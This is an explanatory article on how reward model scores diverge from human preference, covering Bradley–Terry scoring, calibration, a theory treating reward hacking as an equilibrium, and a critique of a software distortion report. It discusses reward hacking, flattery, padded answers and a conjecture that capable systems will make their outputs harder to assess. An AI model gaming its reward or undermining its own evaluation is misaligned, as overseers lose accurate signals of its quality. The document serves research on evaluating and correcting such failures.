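# Measuring how reward model scores depart from human preference, and what a distortion report can tell you

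## What a reward model scores, and what its scores are compared with

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to reflect how much people would like that answer. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model learns to produce answers that people prefer. This training requires a score for every answer the language model tries, and there are far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores for the other answers. The policy is the language model that developers train to get high scores, or whose answers they select by score.

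A policy learns from the reward model's scores even when they depart from what people prefer. Researchers call a systematic departure distortion, and they measure it in several ways. Interpreting any of these measurements requires knowing what a score means and what the researchers compared it with.

### From comparisons to a score

The basic data are preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the answer that people preferred. The labels come from paid annotators, from users who vote, and increasingly from language models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs and trained a family of reward models on a curated 26 million. Human annotators took part only in the first stage of curation, which yielded about one million pairs. Language models and earlier reward models sorted the rest, so much of the "human preference"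 in such a dataset is a model's estimate of what people prefer.

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, with a layer that has one output. In *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, Nadaf (2026) writes that output as r = w·h + b. Here h is the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the answer, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant.

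Turning pairs into scores takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B for a prompt x is

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted preference for A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the prediction is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 2 points gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

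Training then adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. If 100 people judge the same two answers and 73 choose A, the total loss is lowest when A's lead is log(73/27), almost exactly 1. In this way, binary labels produce a graded score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. Real datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, so the network combines evidence from similar pairs.

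### What the comparisons leave open

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the general case, in which any function f(x) of the prompt alone is added to all the scores. The factor e^f(x) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the preference probability, and cancels. The best policy under the usual RLHF objective does not change either.

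A score of 7 for a poem and a score of 3 for an answer about tax do not show that the poem is the better answer, because the training data does not fix a zero point for either prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a score of 7 is also not a probability. Standard preference pairs only compare answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require this, and argues that comparisons across prompts can even improve annotation quality. Such comparisons would also tie the zero points together.

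In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model trained on conversations with an assistant. They sampled 100 answers to each of ten prompts and plotted every answer's score against its rank among the 100. The relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. To correct for this, they replace an answer's raw score with the share of sampled answers to the same prompt that score lower. They call the result a "calibrated" reward, though not in the statistical sense of the word.

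Doubling every score changes the predictions (a 73% preference becomes 88%), so the data provide some information about scale for a model trained purely on the Bradley–Terry formula. But reward models with different designs use different units. Nadaf measured the average score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer in two openly available models. One, from the Skywork series, has a single output, and the other, ArmoRM, combines 19 quality scores.

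| Type of test pair | Average gap, Skywork | Average gap, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6.4 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 9.4 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 5.2 | 0.05 |

On a small diagnostic set, ArmoRM scored the preferred answer higher 94.2% of the time and Skywork 93.5%. ArmoRM's score gaps are small because of the units it uses, and the Bradley–Terry formula would turn them into predictions between 50.5% and 52.5%, little better than a coin toss. A half-point bonus for long answers would hardly matter in Skywork but would outweigh everything else in ArmoRM, so a distortion reported in raw points means little until it is converted to a common scale.

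Human preferences may also violate the Bradley–Terry assumption. People may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the developers sampled for comparison. Two teams could therefore ask the same people about different mixes of answers and get different scores, even if neither team made a mistake.

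### Accuracy, calibration and two kinds of error

The most common test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the human-preferred answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure works for models that score on different scales because it uses only the order of the two scores.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy, the share of human votes a reward model agrees with, on 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. It left out ties. The best purpose-built reward model in its results agreed with 66.6% of the votes. A year later, Liu and colleagues reported 77.3% on the same benchmark for a much smaller model. Perfect agreement is not realistic because people disagree with each other. Balashankar and colleagues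 cite earlier work in which human raters often agreed on less than 77% of comparisons. Accuracy also varies by subject. In *DualEval* (2026), one public reward model picked the human winner in 71% of 120 maths pairs and 57% of 195 coding pairs.

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose the answers it favours. For example, among all the pairs for which it predicts a 73% preference, people should have chosen the favoured answer in 73%. Calibration is usually summarised by the expected calibration error. This groups the predictions into bins and takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

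A model can do well on accuracy and badly on calibration, or the reverse. If a model's scores differ by exactly 1 on every pair, it predicts that people will choose its favoured answer 73% of the time. If they do, its calibration error is zero. Doubling all its scores leaves its accuracy at 73% but raises its predictions to 88% and its calibration error to 15 percentage points.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely calibration and accuracy are linked in reward models from a public leaderboard. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the link was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Scores on the wrong scale can be corrected. *WildReward* (2026) fits a logistic function to half of the test pairs to convert score gaps into probabilities, and finds an average error below 3% on the other half. This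 conversion doesn't change the order of the answers, so it cannot help a model that puts the wrong answer first.

Neither figure separates random error from systematic distortion. Two reward models could each get 250 of 1,000 pairs wrong, giving both an accuracy of 75%. The first model's mistakes might favour the longer answer about as often as the shorter one, while nearly all of the second's favour the longer answer. Random errors have no common direction and tend to cancel in an average, but a policy can learn to exploit the second model's bias by writing longer answers. To find such a bias, someone has to think of a property of the answers and then sort the errors by it.

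Developers also often treat disagreement among people as random error, and the standard practice is to keep only the majority label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets with several annotators per pair. They found diverging preferences in about 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In the samples they read, the disagreements came mostly from different tastes in length or format and from prompts open to more than one reading. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second.

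Reward models largely fail to distinguish ties from clear preferences. A large Skywork model gave its favoured answer an average probability of 84% on pairs where the annotators agreed, and still 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. An accuracy figure that leaves out ties, as Frick and colleagues' does, cannot reflect the model's confidence on tied pairs.

### What to hold the scores against

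Each study picks a reference standard for what people prefer, and that choice can determine whether the study finds a distortion at all.

Crowd votes are plentiful and come from real use, but voters don't have to check facts before voting. Liu and colleagues sought more considered judgements by requiring annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code run before judging it. They compared three ways of labelling, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average by 0.4 points. A written guide to what a good answer needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol with tools increased it to 3.2. Checking evidently changes the labels, but part of the gain may reflect how the benchmarks score answers, since most of the reward-model benchmarks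 that *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists mark answers by correctness.

A third possibility is to use expert weights, where specialists list the qualities that matter and give each a weight. The reference score is the weighted sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes this as r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where s is the answer's score on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. Readers can then inspect the values behind the score, although someone still has to choose them.

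When a prompt has a checkable answer, responses can be marked as correct or incorrect without asking for anyone's opinion. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt from language models on five established tests in areas such as mathematics and coding, and marked each one automatically. They assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Correctness doesn't measure tone, and it can't be used for the many requests that have no single right answer.

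Some studies save money by using another reward model, instead of human labels, as the ground truth. Balashankar and colleagues used a larger model that matched human labels on 76% to 78% of pairs, a gap they acknowledge. Such a test cannot detect any bias that the two models share.

A made-up example shows how much it matters what the scores are compared with. The prompt is "Which is farther north, Rome or New York?" Answer A is "Rome, by a little." Answer B is "New York, which is why its winters are so much colder." A is correct. B is wrong, but it matches what many people expect and offers a reason. Suppose a reward model scores B 1 point higher than A, which predicts that people will prefer B 73% of the time.

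| Reference standard | Supposed verdict | The reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd votes | 73 of 100 voters choose B | Faithful, even in the size of the gap |
| Considered judgement | Annotators look at a map and choose A | Distorted |
| Expert weights: accuracy 0.7, explanation 0.3 | A gets 0.7, B gets 0.3 | Distorted |
| Expert weights: accuracy 0.4, explanation 0.6 | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.6 | Right order |
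| Correctness | A | Distorted |

Which of two real models is more distorted can also depend on whether their scores are compared with crowd votes or with correctness. In the results of Liu and colleagues, an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters agreed with 63.6% of crowd votes, against 59.2% for a smaller model called OffsetBias. On correctness, OffsetBias scored higher, with 64.1% against 61.9%.

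### Three meanings of distortion

The word "distortion" also has different meanings in different lines of research. In one body of theory, it is the weight a quality has in driving the policy, divided by the weight people give that quality. A value of 1 means no distortion, and values can be above or below 1. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of many people, distortion measures the loss of average utility. It is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could give its users to the average utility they actually get, so 1 is the best possible value and larger values are worse.

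Experimenters usually use "distortion" to mean that a reward model disagrees with people about a chosen attribute. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) produce two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one respect, such as length or jargon, and count how often the reward model and the human majority favour different versions. They call this share the miscalibration rate, and its ideal value is zero. The rate does not involve predicted probabilities, so a model that is perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense could still have a high one.

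## Theory: comparing what the score rewards with what people value

A reward model can distort a policy by leaving out something people value. Suppose people value accuracy, clarity and candour in an answer, but the score responds only to clarity. A policy with limited resources will tend to devote them to clarity. Economists studied this problem in employees long before reward models existed, and Wang and Huang (2026) applied the theory to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. "Reward hacking" means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

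Wang and Huang measure distortion separately for each quality, as a ratio of weights. They intend this weight-ratio distortion index to predict before deployment which qualities a policy will neglect and which it will overdo. Their result about omitted qualities holds under mild conditions, but their rule for reading the index can give the wrong answer.

### Paying people for what can be measured

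Economists call the person who wants work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

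A model of a home-remodelling contractor makes the critics' case precise. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy and care over details, which the homeowner can't. A job done without any care is worth nothing. The contractor enjoys working up to a point, so will do some work for a fixed wage and is willing to divide it however the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all their attention into that, and the job becomes worthless. The homeowner therefore does best to pay a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

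This result depends on the tasks competing for the same attention. If teaching basic skills also made it easier to teach thinking, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula would give a larger bonus for test results.

George Baker studied a related problem in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). As Holmstrom and Milgrom summarise it, the principal sees only an imperfect proxy for the value of the agent's work, so the agent puts effort into the wrong situations. The best response is again to weaken the incentive. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker described performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. This distinction resembles the one between systematic and random error in a reward model.

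*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied the multitask result to AI. Designers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers. A full reward for speed might make the car less cooperative, so a deliberately weaker reward could produce better driving overall.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a robot that changes a world with limited resources to increase an objective that includes only some of the attributes people care about. They proved that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Until then, the robot can raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources on something the objective rewards. They illustrate the model with a content recommender that affects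 advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Rewarding any two of the four raised total value at first and then lowered it.

Wang and Huang cite neither of these AI papers. They add an index for each quality and a policy whose objective partly reflects what people value.

### The model, step by step

An answer has N quality dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K < N of them. The policy has a budget B of effort to divide among all N. Effort is a loose notion for a language model, and could mean the length of an answer or the computation behind it. Effort e_i on dimension i produces quality q_i = g_i(e_i). More effort always raises quality, but each extra unit raises it less than the one before. The first bit of effort is extremely productive, so a policy whose objective gives a dimension any weight will put some effort into it.

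People value the result at

W = Σ w_i · q_i,

where w_i is the human weight on dimension i. The reward model gives weight r_i to each dimension it evaluates. The policy maximises a mixture of the two:

λ · (sum of r_i · q_i over evaluated dimensions) + (1 − λ) · (sum of w_i · q_i over all dimensions).

The parameter λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the evaluation drives the policy. At λ = 1 the policy optimizes only the score, and at λ = 0 it optimizes only what people value.

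Collecting the terms for each dimension gives the total weight that drives the policy. For an evaluated dimension it is λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i. For any other dimension it is (1 − λ)·w_i. Dividing by w_i gives the index:

- D_i = λ · r_i / w_i + (1 − λ) for evaluated dimensions
- D_i = 1 − λ for the rest

To find how the policy divides its budget, consider the last unit of effort on each dimension. If that unit earned more in one place than in another, the policy would gain by moving it. At the best allocation it must earn the same everywhere. Writing g_i′ for the extra quality from a little more effort, the first-order conditions are:

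- for the policy, D_i · w_i · g_i′(e_i) = μ* on every dimension
- for the ideal allocation, w_i · g_i′(e_i) = μ° on every dimension

The numbers μ* and μ° are budget multipliers. Each is the gain from one more unit of budget, measured by the policy's objective for μ* and by people's values for μ°.

### Why unevaluated qualities lose out

Wang and Huang's main claim is that the policy puts less than the ideal effort into every unevaluated dimension. This can be proved by contradiction in a few steps if λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, no reward weight is negative, and at least one is positive.

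1. Suppose some unevaluated dimension gets at least its ideal effort. Returns diminish, so its last unit of effort produces no more quality than under the ideal allocation. The two first-order conditions then imply that μ* is at most (1 − λ)·μ°.
2. Every other unevaluated dimension has the same index, 1 − λ, so it also gets at least its ideal effort.
3. Every evaluated dimension has an index of at least 1 − λ, so it too gets at least its ideal effort. One with a positive reward weight has a higher index and gets strictly more than its ideal.
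4. Total effort is then larger under the policy than under the ideal allocation. But both use exactly the budget B, so the supposition was false.

If λ is 1, the policy puts no effort into unevaluated dimensions, which is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result. The condition on negative weights matters because a reward model may penalise something people value, such as admitting uncertainty. The policy would then shift effort away from that quality, and could shift some of it to an unevaluated one.

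The theorem holds for any training method, provided that the policy responds to its evaluation, the budget is limited and the evaluation is incomplete. Wang and Huang therefore call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug, and they explain flattery and padded answers the same way.

### The wrong threshold

Corollary 1 uses the index D to predict how effort is distributed. When D = 1, the policy's weight on a dimension equals people's weight. A dimension with D above 1 should get too much effort, and one with D below 1 too little. But the budget is limited, so the effort a dimension gets also depends on how heavily the policy weights the others, and its own D may not be enough to predict it.

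Dividing one first-order condition by the other gives

g_i′(policy's effort) / g_i′(ideal effort) = (μ*/μ°) / D_i.

A dimension gets too much effort when the left side is below 1, which happens when D_i exceeds μ*/μ°. The correct threshold for D_i is therefore the ratio of the two budget multipliers, and that ratio need not equal 1.

The rule fails in a small example with three dimensions, where effort e spent on a dimension produces quality 2√e on it. People give each dimension a weight of 1. The reward weights are 1.2 and 6 on the first two dimensions, and the evaluation does not cover the third. Lambda is 0.5. The effort budget is 3, so the ideal is to spend one unit on each dimension.

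With this production function, effort is proportional to the square of D_i · w_i. The three squares are 1.21, 12.25 and 0.25, which add up to 13.71. The first dimension gets 1.21/13.71 of the budget, or about 0.26 units.

| Dimension | Human weight | Reward weight | D | Forecast of Corollary 1 | Ideal effort | Policy's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Too much | 1 | 0.26 |
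| Second | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | Too much | 1 | 2.68 |
| Third | 1 | none | 0.5 | Too little | 1 | 0.05 |

The first dimension has an index above 1 but receives about a quarter of the effort it should. The threshold for excess effort here is 2.14, because the second dimension attracts effort so strongly. A team that followed Corollary 1 would watch for an excess of the first quality while the policy was putting too little effort into it.

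The failure also occurs if quality grows with the logarithm of effort instead of its square root. Effort is then proportional to D_i · w_i itself, and the threshold is the average index, 1.7. The first dimension gets 0.65 units, which is still too little.

### The problem of units

Another weakness of the rule is that Wang and Huang do not specify a common unit for human weights and reward weights. D needs one because it adds a term containing r/w to a plain number. Human weights might come from a questionnaire, and reward weights from a model that scores in arbitrary points. The missing unit matters in practice because reward models with different designs score on very different scales.

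In the three-dimension example, dividing every reward weight by 10 while leaving λ at 0.5 lowers the index for the second dimension from 3.5 to 0.8, and Corollary 1 then predicts too little effort. But the first-order conditions give 1.6 units of effort, still well above the ideal of 1.

If dividing by 10 only changes the units, λ must also change to keep the policy's behaviour the same. Raising λ from 0.5 to 10/11 does this exactly. The three efforts return to 0.26, 2.68 and 0.05, but the indices become 0.2, 0.64 and 0.09. The same policy has an index of 3.5 or 0.64 on its most overdone quality, depending on the units. A team could make both sets of weights add up to 1, but it would still need an estimate of λ on that scale.

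Economists have a measure that avoids this difficulty when a score alone drives the agent. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, builds on Baker's later work and treats the values and the measure's weights as two arrows. The measure is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

(Σ w_i · r_i)² / (Σ w_i² · Σ r_i²).

The squared cosine of the angle between the human and reward weight vectors equals 1 when the two sets of weights are proportional. For the example's human weights (1, 1, 1) and reward weights (1.2, 6, 0), it is 0.46, and multiplying every reward weight by 10 doesn't change it. In Budde's simplest setting, an agent indifferent to risk would deliver a share of the best possible surplus equal to this squared cosine.

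The squared cosine is one number for the whole measure, so a developer cannot use it to tell which quality will suffer. Budde also shows that it misleads when work on one task makes another task easier. In an example with two such tasks, the principal values only one but the measure rewards both equally. The squared cosine is 0.5, yet the agent delivers 75% of the best possible surplus.

### What the index can still tell you

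The threshold is a kind of average of the values of D, and the kind depends on how effort turns into quality. If every index were above the threshold, the policy would put more than the ideal effort into every dimension and exceed its budget. If every index were below it, some of the budget would go unused. So unless all the indices are equal, the dimension with the highest D always gets too much effort and the one with the lowest D always gets too little. Predicting what happens to the dimensions in between also requires the production functions.

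Changing units also leaves the ratios between indices unchanged, provided λ changes to match. In the example, the second dimension's index is 3.2 times the first's in either set of units.

These ratios measure effort relative to the ideal, not the amount of effort. Suppose people give two qualities weights of 4 and 1, the reward weights are 4 and 2, λ is 0.5 and the budget is 17. With the square-root function, the ideal efforts are 16 and 1. The indices are 1 and 1.5, but the policy puts 14.9 units into the first quality and 2.1 into the second, so the quality with the lower index gets about seven times as much effort. D ranks the amount of effort only when people weight the qualities equally and effort is equally productive on each.

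### The assessment procedure

Wang and Huang turn their theory into a seven-step procedure for finding a model's weak points.

| Step | What a team does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the quality dimensions of the task | Expert knowledge, earlier literature or user research |
| 2 | Estimates the human weights w | Answers from users about their preferences, or scores from experts |
| 3 | Estimates the reward weights r | Gradients from inside the reward model, or tests with altered answers |
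| 4 | Computes D for each dimension | The results of steps 2 and 3 in a common unit, and a value for λ |
| 5 | Ranks the dimensions by D | Production functions, to judge the middle of the ranking |
| 6 | Adds monitoring or adjusts the reward model where the risk is high | Some way to measure the neglected qualities |
| 7 | Checks whether the system is capable enough to undermine its own evaluation | An estimate of a threshold whose existence is a conjecture |

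Step 2 assumes that there is one set of human weights to find, although people disagree about how much each quality matters.

Step 3 is harder than the formula makes it look. A gradient describes how the score responds to small changes in the numbers a model computes, but those numbers aren't labelled with qualities such as accuracy, so a team has to work out which combination of them represents the quality it has in mind. Using altered answers avoids this problem, but an alteration can change more than one quality at once. Adding an explanation, for example, also makes an answer longer.

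Real reward models don't apply one constant weight to each quality either. For such cases, Wang and Huang replace r_i and w_i with slopes, which measure how much the score and people's valuation each change when an answer has slightly more of a quality. They take these slopes at the equilibrium, meaning at the answers the policy gives after training. A team that wants a forecast before training doesn't have those answers. It can measure slopes on its current answers, but those slopes may change as training changes the policy.

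None of the seven steps estimates λ, even though every value of D depends on it. In principle, a team could infer λ from how much effort a trained policy still puts into unevaluated qualities, but that would require training the policy first, so the estimate would come too late to serve as an early warning.

It is also unclear what λ measures. The model assumes that any motivation the policy does not get from the evaluation matches people's weights exactly. Wang and Huang name RLHF as a way to instil those values, but RLHF trains the policy on a reward model's scores, so the policy's values may have the same omissions as the reward model. An unevaluated quality could then have a true index well below 1 − λ.

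Corollary 2 concerns how to divide resources between widening the evaluation and improving the policy's values. Wang and Huang call the two complements and recommend developing them together, but their inequality implies the opposite. Under the inequality, gaps in the evaluation do more damage when λ is high, so wider evaluation is worth most when the policy shares people's values least. At λ = 0 the policy already chooses the ideal allocation, and further evaluation would gain nothing. There may still be good practical reasons to work on both at once.

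Step 7 depends on the claim that, beyond some level of capability, a system will spend part of its effort making its outputs harder to assess. Wang and Huang call this claim a conjecture and say their proof is incomplete.

### Who decides what counts as a quality

Wang and Huang accept that the list of dimensions is subjective, but argue that their results hold for any list that the evaluation covers only in part. This defends the theorem, but the individual values of D still depend on how the list is drawn up. One team may list accuracy as a single dimension and find that the reward model evaluates it. Another may separate easy-to-check facts from hard-to-check ones and find that the reward model does not evaluate the second group. The second team would give the hard-to-check facts an index of 1 − λ, while the first would see no gap.

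Qualities may also overlap. Careful reasoning can improve both accuracy and coherence, so a policy optimized for one may also improve the other. Wang and Huang reply that such spillovers weaken the distortion but do not remove it, as long as some unevaluated qualities are not perfectly correlated with the evaluated ones.

This is a fair claim about effort, but the quality people receive can rise even when effort falls. Take three dimensions with human weights 3, 1 and 1 and a budget of 14, and let work on the second also raise the third by the same amount. Under the square-root function, the ideal efforts are 9, 4 and 1, and the third quality reaches 6. Suppose the reward weights on the first two dimensions are 3 and 6, the third is unevaluated and λ is 0.5. Direct effort on the third dimension falls from 1 to 0.14, but its quality rises to 6.7 because the policy puts 8.9 units into the second.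 A low D would be a false alarm about the third quality, and the first dimension would lose the most quality.

Another objection is that one reward model can judge an answer as a whole, so no list of dimensions is needed. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the policy only one dimension of feedback, however complex the model that produces it. They argue that it therefore leaves almost all of an answer's quality uncontrolled.

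The paper's own model gives reason to doubt that a single-number score must distort the policy. People's overall valuation W is also a single number. If a reward model returned exactly W, then r would equal w on every dimension, every D would be 1, and the policy would choose the ideal allocation. A single score does make it harder to diagnose what went wrong, but whether it distorts the policy depends on how the score responds to each quality.

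### More tools, more gaps

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems gain tools such as search engines, code interpreters and email, because each new tool can interact with all the existing ones. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Connecting one more tool takes a roughly constant amount of engineering, but the work of testing every pair grows with the square of the number of tools, and evaluation budgets rarely grow that fast.

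If a team can run four interaction tests per tool, it covers 40 of the 45 pairs (89%) with ten tools, but only 400 of 4,950 (8%) with a hundred. The covered share falls towards zero as the number of tools increases. Wang and Huang infer that reward hacking grows more severe without bound.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion needs further assumptions. The argument assumes that a fixed fraction of pairs create new qualities that matter, and it counts those qualities without weighting them by importance. If most pairs hardly interact, an evaluation that covers 8% of them may cover most of what people care about. A general test, such as whether the system deleted files it should have kept, can also cover many pairs at once. Adding tools increases the number of unevaluated qualities, but the index for each one stays at 1 − λ.

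The argument predicts that giving the same base model more tools should worsen the qualities that nobody evaluates, which researchers could test. Nadaf built a version of the tool-count argument into the reward-lens software, alongside a different index with the same name, but included the effect as an assumption and the software does not test it.

### The missing experiment

Wang and Huang's paper contains no experiments. They list empirical validation as future work and suggest varying the effort budget, the coverage of the evaluation, the number of tools and the reward weights. A direct test of D would measure human weights, reward weights and λ before training, compute the index, and then check which qualities the trained policy neglected. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

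The closest evidence comes from *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which changed reward weights for another purpose. It trained language models to turn written descriptions of processes into formal process models. It scored the results on syntactic, semantic and pragmatic quality, and compared a baseline reward with three variants that each emphasised one of these qualities. In Wang and Huang's model, increasing the reward weight on one quality while keeping the other weights fixed should draw effort towards that quality.

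Weighting a quality more heavily in the reward did not reliably improve it. In one comparison, the baseline beat all three variants on every quality, including the one each variant emphasised. For the language model Qwen, every variant raised pragmatic quality and lowered syntactic quality, whichever quality the reward favoured. The pragmatic variant raised pragmatic quality by 0.023 and semantic quality by 0.022, but lowered syntactic quality by 0.079. One policy ended up producing similar, poor outputs whatever description it received.

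These results count against an assumption behind the index, that training finds the best allocation for whatever weights the reward contains. A policy that gets stuck on one kind of output can neglect a quality even when the reward gives it extra weight, and D has no term for this. The results don't refute the index itself, because the rewards covered all three qualities and the study measured neither human weights nor λ.

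## A software distortion report, worked through

Wang and Huang's procedure requires human weights, reward weights and a value for λ, and few developers have all three. The open-source library reward-lens provides a much quicker calculation. A user supplies a reward model, a list of qualities and some test pairs, and the software returns a DistortionReport. Nadaf, the library's author, bases the report on Wang and Huang's theory and describes it as a move from detecting reward hacking to predicting it.

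But the library computes something different under the same name. Its coverage-based distortion index measures how weakly a set of test pairs covers a quality, compared with the best-covered quality. The result depends heavily on which pairs the user includes, and a quality can get the worst possible value even if the reward model makes no mistakes on it.

### Inputs, fields and formulas

The user types in the names of some qualities and supplies probes for them. A probe is a prompt with two answers, one of which the user has marked as better on that quality. One probe can count towards several qualities. The software scores both answers and subtracts the worse answer's score from the better one's, so a positive difference means the reward model ranked the pair correctly.

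Three formulas turn these differences, written Δ, into the index:

- Probe score: c = (Δ − Δ_min) / (Δ_max − Δ_min)
- Effective coverage of a quality: C = 1 − Π(1 − c), multiplying over all the probes for that quality
- Distortion: D = 1 − C / C_max, where C_max is the coverage of the best-covered quality

The first formula puts every probe on a scale from 0 to 1. The second has the same form as the chance that at least one of several independent alarms goes off. Two probes that each score 0.5 give a coverage of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. A quality with no probes has a coverage of 0, so its D is 1.

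| Field in the report | What it contains |
|---|---|
| quality_dimensions | The names the user typed in |
| coverage_matrix | The probe scores, by probe and quality |
| effective_coverage | C for each quality |
| per_dimension_distortion | D for each quality |
| under_covered_dimensions | The qualities whose D is above a threshold |
| predicted_hacking_severity | A forecast of how serious the hacking will be |
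| recommendations | Suggestions for the user |

The description of the index omits the threshold's value and the formula for the predicted severity. To compare two reports, a reader has to look up both in the code and check that they were the same in each version.

It is also unclear which probes Δ_min and Δ_max refer to. If the software took them separately for each quality, the best probe for every quality would score 1. Every quality with at least two different results would then get a D of 0, and a quality with only one probe would produce 0/0. Readers could learn little from the index except whether a quality had probes. The following calculations therefore take the range over all the probes in the test set, which makes more sense.

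### A safety test passed, and a distortion of 1

Suppose a user lists helpfulness, safety and honesty. Two helpfulness probes give differences of 4 and 2 points, one safety probe gives a difference of 1, and honesty has no probe. All three differences are positive, so the reward model ranked every pair correctly.

The differences range from 1 to 4. The helpfulness probes score (4 − 1)/3 = 1 and (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, and the safety probe scores (1 − 1)/3 = 0. Safety therefore gets a D of 1, the same as honesty, even though the model scored the safer answer higher.

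The user then adds a formatting probe, which is unrelated to safety, and the reward model gets it wrong by 2 points. The range now runs from −2 to 4, so the safety probe scores (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5.

| Quality | Differences | D with the first three probes | D with the formatting probe added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Honesty | No probe | 1 | 1 |
| Formatting | −2 | Not listed | 1 |

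The reported distortion of safety has halved because the model failed a test of something else. The safety pair and the model's scores for it have not changed.

This happens because the probe with the largest difference always scores 1 and the one with the smallest always scores 0. The quality that has the largest difference therefore gets a D of 0, however poor the model is. If a user lists two qualities with one probe each, one will get a D of 0 and the other a D of 1, whether the differences are 4.1 and 4.0 or 4 and −4. Dividing by the best coverage, which is always 1, has no effect.

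The average score gaps for Skywork and ArmoRM, the two reward models used to validate the library, give a more realistic example. If each average came from a single probe, safety would get a D of 0 in both models because it has the largest gap. Correctness would get a D of 1 in both because it has the smallest gap, even though both models scored the correct answer higher on average. Helpfulness would get a D of 0.61 in Skywork and 0.25 in ArmoRM.

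The scaling solves the problem of units, because multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves every D unchanged. But it also discards the zero point, so D can't show whether the model put a pair in the right order.

### More probes, less distortion

Repeating a probe increases coverage. In the four-probe example, entering the same safety pair three times raises the coverage of safety from 0.5 to 0.875 and lowers its D to 0.125. The product formula would suit independent tests, but a copied pair adds no information and a close paraphrase adds very little.

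Even pairs that the model gets wrong can count as coverage. Suppose the differences in a test set run from −6 to 4, and a safety probe has a difference of −1. The model scored the less safe answer higher, but the probe still gets a normalized score of (−1 + 6)/10 = 0.5. Three such probes again give safety a D of 0.125, even though the model got all three wrong.

The index is nearly useless on a test set of reasonable size. If a quality has thirty probes that score only 0.3 each, its D is 0.00002. Collecting more data usually makes a measurement more reliable, but under the product formula it pushes D toward zero whatever the model is like, so almost any quality with dozens of probes looks undistorted.

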